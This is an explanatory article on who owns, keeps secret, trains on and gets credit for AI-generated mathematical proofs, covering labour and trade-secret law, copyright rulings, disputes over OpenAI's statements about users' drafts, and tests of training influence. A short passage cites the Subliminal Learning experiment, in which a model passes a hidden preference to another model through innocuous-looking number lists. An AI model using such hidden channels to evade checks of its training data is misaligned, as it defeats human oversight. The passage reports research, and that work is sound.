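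A researcher who works in two places, such as a mathematician who spends a summer at a lab, may sign conflicting contracts. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2011), a Stanford researcher had agreed to assign his inventions to the university. While learning a technique at the company Cetus, he signed a second agreement, which used the words "do hereby assign". The lower court treated the Stanford agreement as a promise to transfer rights later and the Cetus agreement as an immediate transfer, so Roche, which had bought part of Cetus's business, gained a share of the patents. The US Supreme Court held that federal funding for the research did not automatically make Stanford the owner.

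Suppose Omar works at a lab in California and spends his evenings working with Petra on a new conjecture. They treat it as a private project and use AI models from several companies. The resulting proof contains a useful algorithm, and they write the paper themselves.

Omar's employer cannot own the theorem, but it might claim his share of the copyright in the paper. US courts generally ask whether the work was the kind the employee was hired to do, whether most of it took place during working hours and at the workplace, and whether the employee did it at least partly to serve the employer. The first test supports the lab's claim, because Omar's job is to prove theorems with AI, but the other two favour him.

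The lab has a better chance of claiming the algorithm, if it can be patented and a person invented it. Section 2870 of California's Labor Code stops employers from claiming inventions that employees develop entirely in their own time, without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless the inventions relate to the employer's business or research. A lab that builds AI for mathematics could argue that nearly any algorithm Omar finds relates to its business or research.

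Omar's choice of model also matters. If he pays for the public version of his employer's model, he can argue that he is an ordinary customer. If he uses an unreleased version, he relies on his employer's equipment and probably its trade secrets, so he loses the protection of section 2870. The rival companies' terms give them no claim to the proof, but they limit how Omar's employer could use the output to build its own models.

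He should also avoid opening the accounts with his work email address, because both OpenAI and Anthropic let an organisation take control of accounts registered under its addresses and see their contents. The companies transfer their rights to the account holder and do not divide them between co-authors, so Petra and Omar would need their own agreement.

The same reasoning applies to Alpöge's work with Buckmaster. Buckmaster calls it a personal collaboration, and Bubeck says it involved internal Anthropic models. If Bubeck is right, Anthropic would have a stronger claim to any patentable method or confidential information in the work, depending on Alpöge's contract. An employer can discipline someone for breaking its rules on outside projects, but mathematicians decide whom to credit.

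### Trade secrets

A company that can't own a mathematical method may still be able to hide it. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information counts as a trade secret if:

- competitors do not generally know it and could not easily find it out by proper means;
- it has economic value because they do not know it;
- its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret.

The law in Britain and the EU is similar. The owner does not have to register anything, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. Formulas and methods can qualify, including abstract ones that patent law excludes.

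RC4, an encryption method that Ron Rivest designed in 1987, was a trade secret of RSA Data Security. In 1994 someone anonymously posted the code to a mailing list. The company could have taken action against whoever leaked it, but strangers could now read and use the method.

Most famous theorems would make poor trade secrets, since a lab gains prestige from a proof only by sharing it. The lab has more reason to hide how it found the proof. For instance, the unpublished prompts behind OpenAI's October proofs could help a competitor. So could a record of the problems its model failed to solve, which would show where OpenAI's methods stop working.

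Algorithms are different because a company can profit from one by running it on its own computers, without customers ever seeing it. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news summaries, reports that papers OpenAI released on 24 November include a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the kind of problem Karmarkar worked on. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm depends on how many variables and constraints the problem has, not on how large its numbers are. Whether or not the algorithm is fast in practice, OpenAI gave up any chance of keeping it a trade secret by publishing it.

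Trade secret law protects against theft and breaches of confidence, but not against someone else having the same idea. US law allows people to discover a secret independently or by taking apart a product they acquired lawfully. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for people to exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it classified. Four years later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found essentially the same system, which became known as RSA after their initials. They published it and obtained a US patent. Cocks received no public credit until GCHQ revealed his work in 1997.

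Independent discovery is a greater threat when several labs have similar models. As an illustration, suppose three rivals each have a 5% chance every month of finding a lab's secret method. The chance that none of them finds it within a year is:

```
0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.16
```

If the monthly chance is 10%, the figure falls to about 2%. This assumes that the rivals' chances are independent, which is doubtful when the rivals train similar models on similar material. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP, released hours apart, suggest that labs can reach the same result at nearly the same time. A rival that finds the method may also publish it or try to patent it.

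### Putting a draft into a chatbot

Someone who tells a trade secret to a person with no duty to keep it confidential can lose all legal protection for it, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Typing the secret into a chatbot may have the same effect, depending largely on the type of account.

The consumer terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain no general promise of confidentiality, and all three companies reserve some right to use what people enter to improve their services. Google warned in its 2024 terms for unpaid use of the Gemini API that human reviewers might read the material. Anthropic promises business customers that it will share their content only with people who need to see it and have a duty to keep it confidential. A company that used such a business account could reasonably say it had taken precautions. This would be harder to argue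 if the company had let its staff paste a secret formula into a free chatbot, though a court might still protect the formula if no competitor had learned it.

Few mathematicians' drafts are trade secrets. An author who plans to post a paper next month is worried about priority, and would struggle to show that the draft's secrecy gives it economic value. But if the draft describes a patentable method, entering it into a chatbot that promises no confidentiality could complicate a European patent application, because the applicant might have to argue that this did not make the method public.

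Even under a business agreement, Anthropic and OpenAI do not have to treat information as confidential if they develop it without using the customer's version. If Ravi entered an unpublished lemma into one company's model and that company's researchers announced the same lemma a month later, he would have to show that they had used his version. Most of the evidence would be on the company's servers.

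OpenAI and Anthropic require users to have permission for whatever they submit. A reviewer who uploads a confidential manuscript, or a collaborator who uploads a draft against a co-author's wishes, may therefore break their contract with the AI company as well as betray the author's or co-author's trust.

### Results from unreleased models

Labs have held back different parts of their mathematical work, with different consequences for outsiders:

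| What the lab holds back | Example | What outsiders cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The internal system that proved Navier–Stokes | Repeat the search |
| The prompts | Most of OpenAI's October proofs | Judge how much people contributed |
| The Lean files | DeepMind's Cohen–Lenstra papers, when announced | Run the computer check |
| The result | An unpublished cryptographic finding | Check it, use it or give credit for it |

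A lab may keep a model private because it is unfinished, expensive to run or commercially valuable, or because people could misuse its other abilities. Mathematicians can still check the model's proofs without knowing how it found them, whereas in most sciences a discovery is hard to trust if others cannot repeat the work. Secrecy is a bigger problem for assigning credit, because without the prompts and logs nobody outside the lab can tell whether a key idea came from the model, an employee or somebody's unpublished draft.

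Access to AI models is also unequal. A mathematician at an AI lab can try a conjecture on the lab's best unreleased model, while a university colleague has to wait for a public version. If priority goes to the first complete proof, working at a lab gives an advantage that has little to do with mathematical ability.

### The cryptographic findings

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that no publicly known method can solve quickly. If a lab finds a fast method for one of them, publishing it could let others read private messages or forge digital signatures. Finding that a problem is somewhat easier than expected is less dangerous, but it can still be a reason to replace a system before anyone develops a practical attack.

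Axios and the Guardian reported on 28 November that Aaronson was "virtually certain" that labs held unpublished cryptographic results, according to a summary on AIAIAI.FYI. No company had announced a concrete result by then, and Axios noted that AI had not publicly broken any widely used encryption.

Two days later, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical weaknesses in post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. According to the same page, The Information reported that a new Cryptography Incident Review Group had discussed the findings at an invitation-only meeting at MIT earlier in November. The Washington Post then reported that technology companies were speeding up encryption upgrades after the US National Security Agency warned them about an unpublished AI discovery in mathematics. It is unclear whether this was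 the discovery Anthropic announced.

The main reason to withhold such a result is to give defenders time. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they usually tell its developers privately and publish the details after a fix is available. Even then, the fix can take time to reach users. AI models from Google and Anthropic found an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, software that many computers use to start up. Its developers added a fix on 15 October, but on 1 December manufacturers were still releasing it for one computer model after another.

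Replacing an encryption method is harder than correcting a program, because experts may need to agree on a new standard and organisations have to update equipment that communicates with other people's. Upgrading protects new messages, but anyone who intercepted and stored old ones could decrypt them once a practical attack became known. Delaying disclosure of the attack helps if the old messages become less sensitive in the meantime.

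When a lab keeps a result secret, other researchers can't check it for mistakes, and they may spend months proving that a system is secure under an assumption the lab already knows is false. Those who find the result independently may later learn that the lab wants credit for it. An invitation-only review is better than no review, but outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers saw enough or had reason to agree with the lab. It is also hard to tell whether a lab withheld a method for security or commercial reasons, since an unpublished method may be a trade secret.

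Secrecy is also hard to maintain once the warnings begin. Telling companies to replace a system suggests that it has a weakness, and attackers could then use their computing power to look for it, as a rival lab can after hearing a rumour. If another lab is likely to find the method soon, the original lab gains only a short delay by withholding it. That is a reason to start replacing the system at once and to set a date for publishing the details, so that they are not withheld indefinitely.

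Cryptography itself offers a partial answer to the problem of trust. In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under standard assumptions, someone who has a proof of reasonable length in a formal system can use a "zero-knowledge proof" to convince others that it exists without revealing how it works. A lab could in principle do this for a Lean file, and publish a hash of the file to establish its date. For a file as long as the Riemann proof, the zero-knowledge proof could take an enormous amount of computation. The lab would also have to reveal the theorem it had proved, and in cryptography an attacker might learn from the statement alone which system to study.

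## Published papers and private drafts as training data

Models that generate proofs learned mathematics from human writing. Most of it was public, but some may have come from unpublished drafts that mathematicians typed into a chatbot or coding tool. For published work, the main legal question is whether a company may copy it for training without permission. People who enter private drafts have usually accepted terms that allow some uses, so disputes tend to concern informed consent and scholarly credit.

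### Permission to train on a published paper

A company that trains a model on a paper has to copy it by downloading the file, storing it and converting the text into tokens. The copyright owner can object unless a legal exception applies. Once authors have transferred their copyright to a journal publisher, the publisher normally decides whether to license the paper for training.

Several academic publishers have sold licences to use their publications as AI training data. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, reported more than $75 million from AI deals in 2024, and Wiley announced two deals worth $44 million in total. Both publish mathematics. Some Taylor & Francis authors complained that they first heard about its deal with Microsoft from the press. Cambridge University Press instead asked its authors to opt in.

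arXiv offers its papers for bulk download, but its default licence does not cover training, so a company still needs the owner's permission or an exception. Authors can choose a Creative Commons licence instead. The Attribution licence permits commercial training if the company gives credit, though it is hard to see how a model trained on millions of papers could credit each of them. The non-commercial versions do not cover a company's commercial use.

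### US law and the Anthropic settlement

In the United States, the labs rely on fair use, an exception that depends on why someone copied a work, what kind of work it is, how much they took and how the copying affects its market. Two federal judges in California applied it to AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because its purpose was so different from the books' own. He also accepted Anthropic's scanning of printed books it had bought, but he did not accept fair use for the more than seven million pirated copies it had downloaded for a permanent library.

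Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, largely because the authors had produced little evidence of harm to their sales. He thought training would be unlawful in many other cases, because a model could flood the market with competing works. That February, a judge in Delaware had rejected fair use in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a company had used a legal publisher's summaries to build a rival search tool.

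On this reasoning, the case against training on research papers is weaker than the case against training on textbooks. A paper is mostly factual, its author rarely earns anything from sales, and a model that proves new theorems does not replace it, whereas a model that writes good introductions to algebra might well replace a textbook. Publishers could also argue that unlicensed training costs them licensing fees. Both California judges rejected that argument, but the US Copyright Office was more sympathetic to it in a May 2025 report. The labs' position is reasonably good for papers they obtained lawfully, but it is not secure, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether training is fair use.

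Anthropic settled the claims over its pirated library for at least $1.5 billion, and the settlement won preliminary court approval in September 2025. It covered about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. Academic books fell within it if they met the same conditions as any others:

- Anthropic had downloaded the book from one of two pirate libraries, Library Genesis or Pirate Library Mirror;
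- the book had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number;
- its owner had registered the copyright in the United States within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

By default, the claims process split payments for trade and university-press books equally between author and publisher. The settlement did not cover journal articles, preprints, or any monograph whose publisher had never registered it in the United States. The registration requirement probably excluded many specialist books from abroad. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not gain a licence for future training.

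### European law

EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing large amounts of material automatically. For scientific research, universities and other research organisations may mine anything they can lawfully access, and publishers cannot prevent this by contract. Anyone else, including an AI lab, may mine material they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right, for instance with a machine-readable notice online. A large publisher can easily add such a notice to its website, but an author on arXiv would find it harder because arXiv controls the site's instructions to the programs that collect web pages. Britain's exception covers only non-commercial research.

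Courts are still working out how far the EU exceptions cover generative AI. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. That month the English High Court held, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, that an image model that does not store its training pictures is not itself an infringing copy. The Munich reasoning would help a mathematician if a model could reproduce paragraphs of their work, but not if it had only learned to use their method.

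Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put new general-purpose models on the market to publish a summary of the models' training material. Companies must state in the official template whether that material included users' prompts. They do not have to list individual papers or conversations there, so an author cannot learn from the summary whether a company used a particular draft. The requirement also applies only to models on the European market, and the model that proved Navier–Stokes was unreleased.

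### What a successful copyright claim would protect

Suppose Ines proves in court that Omar's lab copied her paper unlawfully. She could receive damages, and the lab might have to delete its copies. But copyright does not cover her counting method, so the lab could keep publishing proofs that use it and could train its next model on someone else's explanation of it.

The damages would not measure the method's importance either. The Anthropic settlement allotted a book of routine exercises the same amount as one that introduced a new theory. Whatever the court decides, the lab should cite Ines if its proof uses her method, but contributing to training does not make her an author. *Authorship in the AI Age*, a May 2026 post on the Computational Complexity blog, argued against listing the mathematicians whose work was in the training data, even if that were possible.

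### The route from a private session to a model

Suppose Petra spends the spring developing a new lemma with an AI coding tool. She uploads her draft, asks the tool to find gaps and corrects it.

Petra's account type largely determines what the company may do with those sessions. According to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out, but by default it does not train on material from business products or the API, which lets customers connect their own software to a model. A university email address does not by itself make an account a business one. If Petra uses a business account but her co-author pastes the same draft into a personal one, the draft has only the personal account's weaker protection.

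Petra could turn training off with OpenAI's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, but opting out does not remove earlier eligible chats, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). If she opts out in June, the company may already have selected her conversations from April. She can also weaken the opt-out by accident, because OpenAI may use a whole conversation for training if she rates one of the replies in it.

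The company keeps the sessions in the meantime. OpenAI normally deletes a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it, with exceptions for legal and security reasons and for chats it has already separated from the account. Anthropic keeps personal users' chats for up to five years if they allow training. Deleting a session therefore may not remove a copy already in another dataset.

Before using a conversation, the company tries to remove personal details. OpenAI uses a model called Privacy Filter, which, by the company's own description, can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Cornelißen (2026), in *Project Lily*, notes that OpenAI accepts that sensitive details can get through. But even perfect filtering would leave the mathematics:

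```
Before:  I'm Petra Novak in Brno. Ines and I think her bound holds for
         every family if we weight each curve by 1/(number of symmetries).
```

After:   I'm [NAME] in [PLACE]. [NAME] and I think her bound holds for
         every family if we weight each curve by 1/(number of symmetries).
```

The second version hides who had the idea but still contains all of it. A specialist might guess the names, because few people work on that bound. De-identification protects Petra's privacy to some extent, but it weakens her claim to credit by removing the part of the record connecting her to the idea.

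Next, the company selects which conversations to use. Outsiders know little about this step, but in September the news site 404 Media reported some details of an OpenAI programme called Project Lily. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, describes how OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real chats and rate the replies. The contractors do not see usernames but may see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user, sometimes including earlier uses and a rough location. According to Cornelißen, they sometimes read whole conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review chats from users who switch the setting on, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

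Finally, the company uses the selected material to train the model. The most direct method is to train it to predict the text of the conversation, which adjusts its internal numbers so that it becomes slightly more likely to produce Petra's reasoning. The company could also use reviewers' ratings to reward certain kinds of answer, or turn her lemma into an exercise for the model. With either of these last two methods, the model might learn something from her work without being trained to reproduce her sentences.

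One conversation among trillions of tokens would normally have very little effect on a model. A long project could have more, because a coding tool may send the same files to the model hundreds of times, and models memorise repeated text more easily. Companies usually remove duplicates for that reason, but drafts that change a little each day are harder to recognise as copies. Willison complained that the labs do not explain what using data to "improve model performance" means in practice. He asked how likely it was that someone's partial solution to a Millennium problem would help a later model solve it for somebody else.

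### OpenAI's statements about Buckmaster's drafts

On the September calls, Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI's staff told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, by his account, got no answer. He has since said that he does not know whether OpenAI used the drafts and that he is not accusing anyone.

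On 8 September OpenAI stated that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public or accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It added that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" this. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data for the solution. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* called OpenAI's assurances specific but impossible to verify from outside.

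A day later OpenAI went further, telling the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training, as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. It gave the same statement to the Australian broadcaster ABC. theHigherGeometer asked why the statement covered only two months, and how OpenAI could now be certain of something it had recently been unable to rule out.

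The two statements are compatible because the second is much narrower. It goes back only two months from 9 September, to early July. That period includes the breakthrough of 15 August, and so the drafts most relevant to the Euler proof, but it leaves out most of a project that had lasted the best part of a year, including much of the groundwork on simpler equations. The second statement also covers only Buckmaster, not Alpöge or anyone else who may have discussed the work with an OpenAI product.

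OpenAI could have good grounds for the stronger statement. If it stopped collecting data for its internal model in June, that data could not include anything Buckmaster typed in July or August. The company has said it began training the model on 28 August, but that does not show when it last added users' conversations to the data. Buckmaster paid for his tools from research funds, but that does not establish whether he had a business account, which OpenAI excludes from training by default.

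### Andreas Thom's challenge

Andreas Thom, a group theorist at the Dresden University of Technology, had asked OpenAI a similar question a month earlier. One of the ten results OpenAI published on 1 August was the first example of a group that is not sofic. A group is sofic if every finite part of its multiplication table can be closely approximated by rearrangements of some finite set of objects. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every group is sofic.

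The crucial step of OpenAI's proof relied on work by Thom and Gábor Kun. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) recalls being pleased to see their theory put to use but curious about how the model had found it. Most experts had expected a solution to come instead from the theory of quantum games. Thom and a colleague in Dresden had spent months discussing the less popular techniques, and possible extensions of them, with ChatGPT.

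Thom wrote to Bubeck and Mark Sellke, another OpenAI researcher, and asked whether his conversations with ChatGPT had been part of the training data or accessible to the model while it reasoned. Sellke's full answer to this question was: "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." Thom did not pursue the matter and wrote another paper with Kun on applications of the ideas.

Thom returned to Sellke's reply after reading OpenAI's statement about Buckmaster and Alpöge, which distinguished between looking up someone's data and training on data derived from it. Thom's question had made the same distinction, but Sellke's reply had not. Thom raised this in a series of posts on Mathstodon, and The Verge reported his challenge about 10 September. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) takes its title from his description of the reply. In his longer account the next day, Thom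 called the reply "materially misleading" and said he could not tell whether Sellke had meant to deny both possibilities or only direct access.

Thom asked OpenAI to explain the basis for its denial, including which privacy settings had applied, which datasets and model versions it had checked, and what it means by de-identified data derived from usage. He had switched training off on 29 June, but his earlier conversations remained eligible for training, and his colleague's account had a separate setting. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), OpenAI did not immediately comment to The Verge. Notebookcheck reported on 10 September that the company had not publicly addressed his posts.

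The evidence that Thom's chats with ChatGPT influenced the proof is weak. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* traces the key step to ideas in two papers, from 2016 and 2019, that any model could have learned from. Thom himself says that using public techniques is not evidence that his conversations played a part. The route's unpopularity is only slightly stronger evidence, because a model that can try many approaches quickly has less reason than a person to avoid an unfashionable one. The evidence would be stronger if the proof contained one of the unpublished extensions that Thom had discussed with ChatGPT.

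Thom's complaint about OpenAI's answer is stronger. A researcher could know that nobody had opened Thom's chats, but would have to check the training data, or know of a rule excluding the chats, to know that they had not been used in training. Sellke may have done one of these, but he did not say so. Thom argues that it would be indefensible for a company to improve a model with users' unpublished research and then race them to publication without their informed consent or credit. That objection holds even if the terms of service make the training legal.

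### Tests that could show influence

The simplest test is for an independent examiner to search the logs of OpenAI's agents, which should list every file they opened, and check whether any came from a user's account. This would test Chen's denial directly, but it would not show what the model had learned before the agents started. The company could also search its stored sessions, and courts can compel this to some degree. OpenAI publicly opposed a New York Times demand for 20 million private ChatGPT conversations, but in January 2026 a judge upheld an order to hand them over in de-identified form.

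Dated snapshots of the training data would provide more evidence. If a company kept a complete copy of each dataset and published its hash at the time, an examiner could later look for Petra's draft in the version that a particular model had used. A draft that she wrote after the last snapshot could not have influenced the model through training. Snapshots are less useful when the draft is older, because an examiner has to recognise its ideas after someone has reworded them. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens within seconds, but it finds only passages that match a model's output exactly.

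Training data that one model generates for another is especially hard to search for traces of a source. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained only on those numbers, developed the same preference. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different base models, and a preference for owls is much simpler than a lemma. Even so, the experiment shows that checking training data for recognisable traces of a source can miss its influence.

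Outsiders who have no access to the data can try a membership-inference test. It measures how surprising a model finds a text, on the principle that a model tends to be less surprised by what it has already seen. For a text of n tokens, the usual measure is the average loss:

```
loss = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]
```

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the i-th token given the previous ones. Petra's draft might have a low loss because the model trained on it, because it resembles published papers, or because it consists of routine algebra. The stronger tests therefore compare the model with others trained with and without the draft.

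In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many such comparison models, with up to a billion parameters each. In realistic conditions, the test ranked a text from the training data above an unseen one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many results for individual texts also changed with random details of the training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that there is usually no reliable way to know how often such a test wrongly identifies a text as training data.

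Suppose a test detects 20% of the drafts that a model trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the probability that the model had trained on Petra's draft was 50% before the test, a positive result raises it to 80%; if it was 10%, to 31%. Petra could get better evidence with a method that Zhang and colleagues suggest. She would insert a random string, chosen from many equally likely ones, into her draft in advance and later check whether the model assigns it a higher probability than the strings she did not choose. If the string survived filtering, this might show that the company had trained on her file, but it would not show that her lemma had helped anyone.

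Influence estimates try to measure that help. They ask how much more surprising the model would find the finished proof if a particular draft had been missing from its training:

```
change in the proof's loss ≈ (1/n) × (g_proof)ᵀ H⁻¹ g_draft
```

Here n is the number of training examples. Each g is a gradient, a list of how much a text's loss changes when each of the model's internal numbers changes slightly, and the matrix H corrects for how those numbers interact. The result is large and positive when learning from the draft would have made the model more likely to produce the proof.

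H is too large to calculate exactly for a leading model, so researchers approximate it. The formula also assumes a simpler training process than the real one. The results can be hard to interpret as well. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues (2025) traced facts that a model had learned back through 160 billion tokens of its training text. The passages with the most influence on an answer were often not the ones that stated the fact. A similar result for a proof would make credit harder to assign, since a page of routine algebra might have more measured influence than the draft containing the idea.

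The closest thing to a direct test is for the lab to retrain the model without the draft and see whether it still finds the proof. The lab would also have to remove paraphrases and related papers that contain the same idea. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found that models retrained without certain passages could sometimes still complete them word for word, partly because near-copies remained in the training data.

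Another difficulty is that the success of any one attempt depends partly on luck. Suppose the original model would find a proof in 60% of full attempts and the retrained one in 40%. A lab would need about 95 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting that difference. At the public rates that Willison used, one Navier–Stokes attempt of 130 billion tokens costs about $6.5 million, so 190 attempts would cost more than $1.2 billion before retraining. The August proofs cost an average of $200 each in computing. For a proof of that kind, 190 attempts would cost about $38,000, and retraining would be the main expense.

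If OpenAI has an older version of the model whose training data ends before Thom's conversations began, an easier test would be to ask that version to find a non-sofic group. If it succeeded by a similar route, that would show that the conversations were not necessary, although they might still have made success more likely. A failure would show little, because the older version could be worse at mathematics for many other reasons. Outsiders would need dated records to trust the result.

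### Policies since September

OpenAI does not appear to have added separate protection for researchers' unpublished work since September. The main safeguards are still the opt-out and the default exclusion for business accounts, which Mills reported at the time. Neither lets a mathematician check what the company did with a draft. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University proposed that mathematicians demand documentation, with dates, of the training data, agents and prompts behind the Navier–Stokes proof.

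Legal pressure has mostly concerned privacy. After the reports about Project Lily, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about outside contractors reading their conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Constantin points to a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a company collecting people's data must tell them at that time who will receive it, even if the recipients cannot identify them. European law also lets people ask a company what personal data it holds about them. Thom could use that right to learn about conversations still linked to his account, but a company may refuse if it can no longer tell which data came from him. These laws protect personal data, which may not include a lemma with no name attached.

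Mathematicians and AI labs have also begun to discuss how they should work together. *Proofs and Prompts* (2026), the organizers' report on the Harvard CMSA summit, describes an October meeting of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. One of its five working groups considered collaboration between academia and AI labs. On 26 October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that it had asked outside experts to organize groups to study its latest results. These groups give specialists a larger role once a proof exists, but do not tell them whether their own drafts helped to train the model that found it.

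## Crediting the human ideas inside an AI-generated proof

Every AI-generated proof draws on published mathematics, whether or not a private draft helped to train the model. Scholarly custom, rather than law, requires whoever publishes the proof to say whose work it draws on.

Mathematicians expect a paper to credit more than its argument strictly needs. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2, has debts of several kinds:

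| Kind of debt | Example | Does the argument need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conjecture | Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura's conjecture that elliptic curves, a type of cubic curve, are "modular" | No, Wiles proved the part he used |
| Guiding idea | Gerhard Frey's suggestion that a counterexample to Fermat would produce an elliptic curve too strange to be modular | No |
| Key lemma | Ken Ribet's proof that Frey was right | Yes |
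| Method | Barry Mazur's theory of how certain symmetries can be deformed | Yes |
| Earlier partial result | Ernst Kummer's proof for a large class of exponents | No |

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be just as valid if Frey had never shared his suggestion. Mathematicians credit him because he showed others which approach to try, and they credit Kummer because readers need to know what people had already proved to judge what is new.

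### Why a model may not know its sources

Suppose Ines's counting method appears in her own paper and in 40 later ones. Most of the later papers mention her once, in the introduction, and then apply "the standard weighting" a dozen times. A model trained on these papers encounters the method far more often than her name, so it may learn to use the method well but recall her name poorly. The model doesn't store the papers with names attached, so if someone asks where the idea came from, it generates an answer the same way it generates any other text. The answer may be correct, but it is not a record of what influenced the proof.

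An agent's logs and the available tests of training data only partly fill that gap. In practice, someone has to compare the finished proof with the literature, as reviewers do when they check attribution in papers by people.

### The Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa programme

The Navier–Stokes proof is a good case because the closest earlier research is recent and its authors can comment. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians after 2013 usually looked for a blow-up by simulating a promising flow on a computer and then accounting for every possible error in the calculation. In his 2021 doctoral dissertation, Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University in Madrid, developed a method that needs no computer. He has since extended it with his supervisor, Diego Córdoba of Madrid's Institute for Mathematical Sciences.

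Their method builds a flow out of infinitely many layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution with its own smooth force, and together they form what Martínez-Zoroa calls an "infinite cascade", which blows up. The difficulty is that infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. As a simplified illustration, suppose that layer n contributes this force at position x:

```
2^(−1.4n) × sin(2ⁿx)
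```

Each derivative multiplies the size of the ripples by 2ⁿ, with these results:

| Layer | Size of the force | Size of its first derivative | Size of its second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.00006 | 0.06 | 64 |
| 20 | 0.000000004 | 0.004 | 4,096 |

The force and its first derivative shrink quickly enough from layer to layer that their sums over all the layers are finite. The second derivative grows, so the combined force has no second derivative. For the combined force to be smooth, the layers' contributions must shrink for derivatives of every order.

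The force in Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's 2023 theorem on the Euler equations was rough. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* gives its regularity as C^(1,1/2−ε), which means it has one derivative and slightly less than half of another. The velocity was also only moderately smooth before the blow-up. With Fan Zheng, they added a weak form of friction in *Finite time blow-up for the hypodissipative Navier Stokes equations* (2024). There the velocity stays smooth until the blow-up, but the force is still rough. For the simpler porous-media equation, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa proved blow-up with a smooth source in 2024. Two large steps remained before the Millennium problem: a smooth force for Euler, and then the full friction of Navier–Stokes.

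### Who credited them

When Buckmaster released his results with Alpöge on 7 September, he wrote that neither of them had started the programme and that no language model had proposed it. He credited its basic idea to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and added that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40. He did not mention Zheng. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, a post on his blog What's new, Tao also described Buckmaster and Alpöge's work as building on that of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

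The pair's porous-media paper, written with a third mathematician, Coiculescu, names the two Spanish mathematicians in its title. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* explains that the three used Claude to identify the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduce its argument. Claude's first version of the new result was too complicated and followed the earlier proof's structure more closely than the final version does. The three simplified it with their own ideas, some of which they drew from similar ideas in convex integration, another technique for fluid equations. Few papers explain so fully where their ideas came from. The three could do so because they had chosen the earlier proof as their starting point and given it to Claude themselves.

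The first version of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* has 16 references, and none is to Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa or Zheng. Its historical section runs from Euler in the 18th century to a 2022 paper on fluids with a singular force, and it credits some fairly obscure tools, such as a 2005 criterion for instability in rotating flows and a 2017 paper on shearing waves. The omission therefore does not reflect a general lack of care, but the section leaves out the closest earlier results, in which people had made similar equations blow up by applying a force.

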